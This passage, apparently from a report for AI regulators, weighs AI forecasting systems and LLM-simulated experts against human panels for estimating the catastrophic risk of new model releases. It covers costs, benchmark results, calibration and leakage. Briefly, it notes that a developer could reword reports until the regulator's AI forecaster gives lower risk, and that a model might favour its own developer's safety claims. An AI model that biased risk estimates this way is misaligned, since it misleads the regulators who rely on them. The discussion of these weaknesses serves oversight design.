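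The table shows the estimated savings from using AI with a standing panel that calls on 40 of its 80 members for each release. Without AI, each release takes the panel 25 days and 400 participant hours. The assumptions are that a research aid saves each person two hours of reading and cuts two days from the week of first estimates, and that AI forecasts added to the panel replace ten people.

| Use of AI | Participant hours per release | Turnaround |
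|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 25 days |
| Research aid | 320 | 23 days |
| Extra panel members | 300 | 25 days |
| In place of the panel | 0 | 7 days |

Adding AI panellists doesn't shorten the schedule, because the human panellists still need time to estimate, discuss and revise, but it gives the regulator a provisional figure by about the second day. If AI replaces the human panel, the organiser needs one day to run the system, one to combine and check its answers, and five for outside review. Staff still have to write the questions and prepare the evidence.

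Some organisations already collect forecasts from both people and AI systems. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasons from three AI companies next to forecasts from an expert survey on politics. Readers can see where the two sets of forecasts differ, which they couldn't do from a single combined number.

### How a forecasting system works

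*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as an ordinary frontier model with a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. One of the most accurate systems, built by the company Cassi, breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves current material and filters out whatever is old or irrelevant. Several language models then forecast from what remains, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. Other systems take the median of the models' forecasts instead.

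*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, calls effective search arguably the most critical part of forecasting. In a live test, the system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search. This matters for regulators because little of the evidence about an unreleased model is on the web, so staff would have to supply it.

Many systems finish with a calibration step, which corrects for a habit of being too cautious or too confident on past questions. One common method, Platt scaling, amounts to this:

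New odds = c × (old odds)^a

The developer chooses *c* and *a* to fit past results. Suppose *c* is 1 and *a* is 1.5, because earlier forecasts were too cautious. A forecast of 70% then becomes 78%, but a forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. A correction fitted to elections and share prices could therefore cut an estimate of catastrophic risk tenfold, without any evidence that the risk is lower. Some bot makers also set a minimum probability to avoid embarrassing misses. A minimum of 1% would put the estimated risk from every AI model at 1% or more. A regulator should ask for both the unadjusted and the adjusted forecasts.

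Running an AI forecaster costs little. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tested AI systems on 169 web research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and it cost $0.53 and took about three minutes per task. Forecasting takes more work than one such task, and the most successful bot makers in an autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 on each question. At that rate, a regulator could run an AI system ten times on each of five questions for about $70. Long test reports might make each run ten times as expensive, but the total of $700 would still be less than the $1,000 that one panellist in the hypothetical panel is paid for ten hours.

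### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of AI models with superforecasters. It uses only questions about the future so that AI models can't have seen the answers. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions, half of which are about pairs of events. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from databases of conflicts, share prices and other statistics. AI teams have 24 hours to answer.

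In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median clearly beat the best of 17 language models, which did about as well as the public's median. By October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the public had fallen from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between AI and superforecasters at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it in November 2026, with a range of January 2026 to November 2027.

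The institute now reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system came closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

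The superforecasters' overall index that month was 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, another company that builds AI forecasters. By November, an entry called model-4 led the tournament leaderboard with 69.5. The leaderboard changes nightly as questions resolve, so a difference of 0.2 between two dates means very little. By this measure, AI had reached the superforecasters' level at roughly the date projected from the trend.

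The superforecaster benchmark is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with superforecasters who last made forecasts in 2024. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, did not work in teams, and numbered only about eight per question, when Good Judgment would normally assign at least 16. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the criticism is fair, since a panel with discussion might well have done better.

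Another problem is that AI systems can copy the forecasts they are given. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 market prices, the model returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 did worse than the market price they were given. None convincingly beat it after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

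No market gives a reliable price for the chance that an unreleased model will help someone kill thousands of people. If a system does well by slightly adjusting a good market price, that is little evidence of how well it would forecast without one. The dataset questions are not much closer to a regulator's problem. Some are about chess players' ratings, and many are easy for a computer because long historical series are available.

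### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs a separate contest between its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the professionals do not answer, so luck on the shared questions can't affect which bots are on the team. People write the questions, which cover subjects such as company results, elections and AI.

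For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and an average of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the right answer 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores to date.

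| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, then almost caught up in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but it doesn't prove equality either, because the spring contest had only 99 shared questions and its result was compatible with anything from a clear human lead to a small AI lead. The best individual professionals were still ahead in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

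The bots were also much faster. In the spring contest, professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's comments, while bots had an hour and a half. The professionals may also have used language models in their research, so their scores may not reflect what people could achieve without AI.

Bots have done at least as well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. A bot called laertes led the summer 2026 standings. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he works with an AI forecasting company. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete.

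A regulator choosing a supplier should not rely on a single contest. In Metaculus's short tournaments, which start every two weeks, FutureSearch's bot finished anywhere from first to 17th between June and October 2026. Performance on several hundred resolved questions, preferably about AI, would be a better basis for the choice.

### People forecasting with AI help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024), the best-known trial of AI as a research aid, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model instructed to give advice like a superforecaster's. Others could consult one designed to be overconfident and prone to ignoring base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice.

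Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, advice that was deliberately bad helped about as much as good advice. People may have used the model's information and ignored its numbers, or talking the question through may have been enough. The results also depended heavily on one unusual question. Without it, accuracy improved by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The sample of 991 people is large, but six questions are too few to establish which kind of assistant is better.

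The models in that trial are long out of date, and newer ones presumably have broader knowledge and make fewer mistakes. But a regulator's panellists would be specialists and superforecasters, who may have less to gain than ordinary participants. Neither difference is a reason to budget for a 24% improvement. It is easier to justify budgeting for the saving in reading time. If an assistant saved 40 people two hours each per release, the time saved would be worth $8,000 at $100 an hour.

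If panellists all use the same AI assistant, they may all make the same mistakes. This could make the panel less accurate even if each panellist becomes more accurate. For example, if the assistant cut each person's expected squared error from 1 to 0.64 but raised the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected squared error of a 40-person average would rise from 0.12 to 0.33, by the error formula used earlier for smaller rosters and leaving shared bias aside. Nobody knows whether the correlation would rise that far. The organiser can reduce the risk by collecting a private forecast from each person before they consult the assistant and another afterwards, and keeping both.

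Organisers could also use AI to summarise a discussion overnight or flag a forecast that looks like a typing error. AI is less promising for writing questions. In Good Judgment's trial runs, AI models wrote questions that relied on data that didn't exist and had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer. Ambiguous wording has caused trouble even in panels that spent months on it, so a person should still test every question.

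### Simulated experts

SaferAI has used language models in place of specialists in most of its cyber risk models. Each LLM-simulated expert first analyses a benchmark task and describes what else a model that could solve it might do. It then sets a plausible range for the quantity being estimated, checks the range for over- or underconfidence, and compares it with real attacks.

Murray and colleagues used five profiles of cybersecurity experts, some of them written by another language model. One is a "red team operator", who is paid to attack companies' systems as a test and cares about what works in practice. The final estimate is the mean of the five resulting estimates. An earlier study used 50 profiles from many professions, but using that many would have taken too much computing for a risk model with hundreds of estimates.

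The team ran four tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the system tell from a description how hard a hacking puzzle is? | It picked up differences in difficulty |
| Do its risk estimates rise when the AI model can solve harder puzzles? | Yes |
| Do they change sensibly with stronger attackers or better defences? | Yes |
| Do they match those of human experts? | They matched one of two groups closely, in both trend and reasons |

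These tests are useful because a system that failed them would be worthless. But the tests on harder puzzles and stronger attackers check only the direction of change, so an estimator could pass them by raising a probability from 5% to either 6% or 60%. The puzzle test does have true answers, though a model may have read about some of the puzzles in training.

A simulated expert's agreement with one human group is also hard to interpret. The two groups in SaferAI's malware workshop reached very different estimates, so a simulated expert could closely match either group and the regulator still wouldn't know which estimate to believe.

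Murray and colleagues compared estimates from simulated and human experts for the same complete risk model. The simulated experts gave substantially lower estimates of how useful an AI model would be to attackers if it could solve all of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, on the grounds that Cybench contains nothing else. Lower estimates of usefulness to attackers lead to lower estimates of harm, so if the human experts were right, replacing them with simulated ones would make AI models look safer than they are.

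The team also asked for estimates based on two similar benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, using AI models with known scores on both. The paired estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or 5.73% in relative terms. Murray and colleagues conclude that the system is internally consistent, which seems right, but a consistent system can still be inaccurate. If the true chance is 40%, a system that answers 10% both times is off by 30 percentage points. Small differences can also compound. If estimates for five stages of an attack each differed by 5.73% in the same direction, the estimated chance of getting through all five would differ by 32%.

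Simulating experts saves specialists a great deal of time, since a human elicitation for one risk model can take a month. The example regulator's budget for reusable estimates included $36,000 in expert pay for each of 12 risk models, so simulated experts would save up to $432,000. A sensible compromise is for people to estimate the few quantities that affect the result most and to check a random sample of the simulated estimates of the rest.

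### Why more runs add little

Ten runs of the same language model are less independent than ten people, because they share training data and often the same search results. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging ten runs removes only 9% of the expected squared error that comes from individual differences, and averaging any number removes at most 10%. With a correlation of 0.4, averaging ten forecasters would remove 54%. Repeated runs also give a narrow spread of answers, which an official could easily mistake for confidence.

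Giving copies of a model different personalities may help a little. Murray and colleagues cite earlier work in which varied profiles improved predictions, but small informal tests at Metaculus found little or no benefit. Profiles can change which considerations a model emphasizes, but they can't supply laboratory experience missing from its training data.

Using models from several developers is a better solution, though the benefit is limited. In FutureSearch's back-test of 2,386 questions, a combination of several agents' forecasts scored 0.116, a small but real improvement on the best single agent's 0.120 (lower is better). Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. In the summer contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten scored −0.26.

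Even the top bots may be less varied than their names suggest. After the spring contest, the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all reported using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. On football matches, leading AI models have agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so taking a majority vote did not improve the forecasts. For a regulator, two or three good systems built on different developers' models are probably enough. After that, money is better spent on human forecasters, who are likely to make different mistakes.

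### Rare events and leaked answers

AI forecasters have answered thousands of questions, but almost none about catastrophes. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved cover much shorter periods. Human panels have the same problem, but that doesn't make the cheaper method good enough, because neither has earned much trust on this subject.

Back-tests would be a quick way to get a longer track record. The tester gives the system old questions and hides everything published after a chosen date. But the answers can leak. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or the search tool may return a page that has been updated since that date. ForecastBench avoids both problems by asking about future events, but testers then have to wait for the outcomes.

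FutureSearch made unusually thorough checks for leakage when it tested Claude Opus 5, whose training data ran up to the month in which many of the questions began. It asked the model about five surprising events from that month, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and the model got none right. It looked for an advantage on questions that resolved soon after training ended, but the model's advantage was smaller on those than on later questions. It also looked for suspiciously confident correct answers and for sources published too late, and found neither.

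A model's stated training cutoff is not reliable enough for back-testing. FutureSearch measured the cutoffs of three models by asking about events with known dates. Two of the models had given cutoffs that were months off, and the third never gave one. Recent training can also help a model even when no answers have leaked, because familiarity with the latest news improves its searches. A regulator should therefore use back-tests to reject bad systems and live questions to choose among good ones.

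### Conflicts of interest and confidential evidence

If Anthropic releases a new Claude model and the regulator uses another Claude model to estimate its risk, the developer has in effect influenced the re-estimate, even if nobody at the company intended to. Training might make a model give more weight to its developer's safety claims, or make it more familiar with the developer's style of argument. The obvious rule is to exclude the developer's own models, but this can reduce accuracy. In FutureSearch's back-test, the two best agents used Claude and scored 0.120 and 0.132 (lower is better). The next best used GPT-6 Astra on a low setting and scored 0.135. A rival's model might also be biased in the other direction, so the regulator should use at least two models.

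Staff can test for favouritism by giving the model the same evidence twice and changing the developer's name the second time. If the estimate changes, they should remove names from all the evidence. Even then, a capable model may recognise a developer from its writing or its test results.

A developer that knew which AI system the regulator used could also test its draft report on that system and reword it until the system forecast a lower risk. This is harder to do with a human panel. To make such testing less useful, the regulator could keep its prompts secret, change models without notice, and give the system raw test results instead of the developer's description of them.

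Sending an unreleased model's confidential test results to an outside AI service might give them to a competitor of the model's developer. Web searches can also leak confidential details if the system includes them in its queries. To reduce both risks, the regulator can have one system search the web using only the public question, then give its findings and the confidential results to a model that runs on the regulator's own computers.

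To run a model on its own computers, a regulator needs one it can download. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.149 in FutureSearch's back-test, noticeably worse than Claude Opus 5's 0.120. If GLM-5.3's weights are available, as those of earlier GLM models were, that gap gives a rough idea of the accuracy the regulator would lose. A specialised model might lose less. Lightning Rod's Foresight-v3 had a Brier Index of 67.7 on ForecastBench, compared with 69.3 for superforecasters (higher is better). Alternatively, the regulator could use an AI company's model under a contract requiring the company to delete the data and keep it from its own researchers, as contracts with human panellists do.

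### Checks a regulator can run

The most useful check is a blind comparison. For a sample of releases, the regulator has a human roster forecast from the same questions and evidence as the AI, without seeing its estimate. After submitting their final forecasts, the human forecasters can read the AI's reasons and say whether they would change anything. The regulator should compare the AI with superforecasters and domain experts separately, because the two groups' estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of eight or more.

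Five comparisons a year would reveal only large differences. Suppose the AI's figure and the human median typically differ by a factor of about three, in either direction. After five releases, the regulator could detect a consistent tendency to go too high or too low only if it were larger than about fourfold. After 20 releases it could detect a tendency of about 1.7-fold, but that would take four years, and by then it would be using a different AI system. When the regulator changes systems, it can give the new one the evidence from earlier releases and compare its answers with the existing human forecasts, as long as those were never published.

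Some other checks need no panel:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Replace the test results with those of a much weaker model | Estimates that hardly depend on the evidence |
| Ask for the chance that no catastrophe happens | Probabilities that don't add up to 100% |
| Ask about 50 deaths and 5,000 deaths separately | A higher probability for the rarer event |
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | Estimates that depend on phrasing |
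| Score several hundred short-run questions about AI | Poor accuracy where answers exist |

Asking 500 short-run questions at $1.40 each would cost $700. A system that fails these checks is not fit for use, but even one that passes may be wrong about catastrophes, for the same reason that SaferAI's simulated experts may be.

### A year with AI estimates

Suppose the example regulator uses AI for all 20 releases and has people review five of them. Staff work on writing questions, preparing evidence and checking the AI's reasoning costs $20,000 per release, and computing costs $1,000 per release. Secure hosting, engineering and the checks above cost another $100,000 a year. The AI estimates cost $520,000 in total, almost all of it for human work. Sending the five releases to a 40-person roster adds $450,000, and keeping the standing panel under contract adds $120,000.

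| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Participant hours a year | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people for every release | $1.92 million | 8,000 | 25 days |
| 10 people for every release | $1.37 million | 3,000 | 20 to 25 days |
| AI for all 20, with 40 people reviewing five | $1.09 million | 2,000 | 7 days, or 25 with review |
| AI for all 20, with 10 people reviewing five | $0.92 million | 750 | 7 days, or 20 to 25 with review |
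| AI alone | $0.52 million | 0 | 7 days |

AI with a 40-person review costs 43% less than a full panel for every release. It also cuts the average workload of the 80 contracted people from 100 hours a year each to 25, which may matter more because specialists are hard to keep. AI alone is cheaper still, but the regulator would have nothing to compare the AI's figures against. Using AI alone would also be hard to defend to a developer, because the regulator could not point to an accepted standard. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

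The regulator has to choose the five releases by day 5, because a 25-day panel must start by then to meet the 30-day limit. Outside reviewers won't have finished checking the AI's estimate at that point. The regulator can use the provisional figure from day 2, provided the panellists don't see it, but shouldn't rely on it alone. If the system underestimates a risk, releases that carry that risk would be less likely to be chosen. The regulator might choose three releases for their new capabilities or high provisional figures, and draw the other two at random.

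AI's speed is most useful when evidence arrives late. If independent testers need two weeks, a human panel that waits for their results finishes on day 39. An AI system can make a first estimate from the developer's results and run again when the independent results arrive on day 14, so the regulator can have a reviewed figure by day 21. If the independent results change the estimate a lot, the regulator still has nine days to ask a few specialists why.
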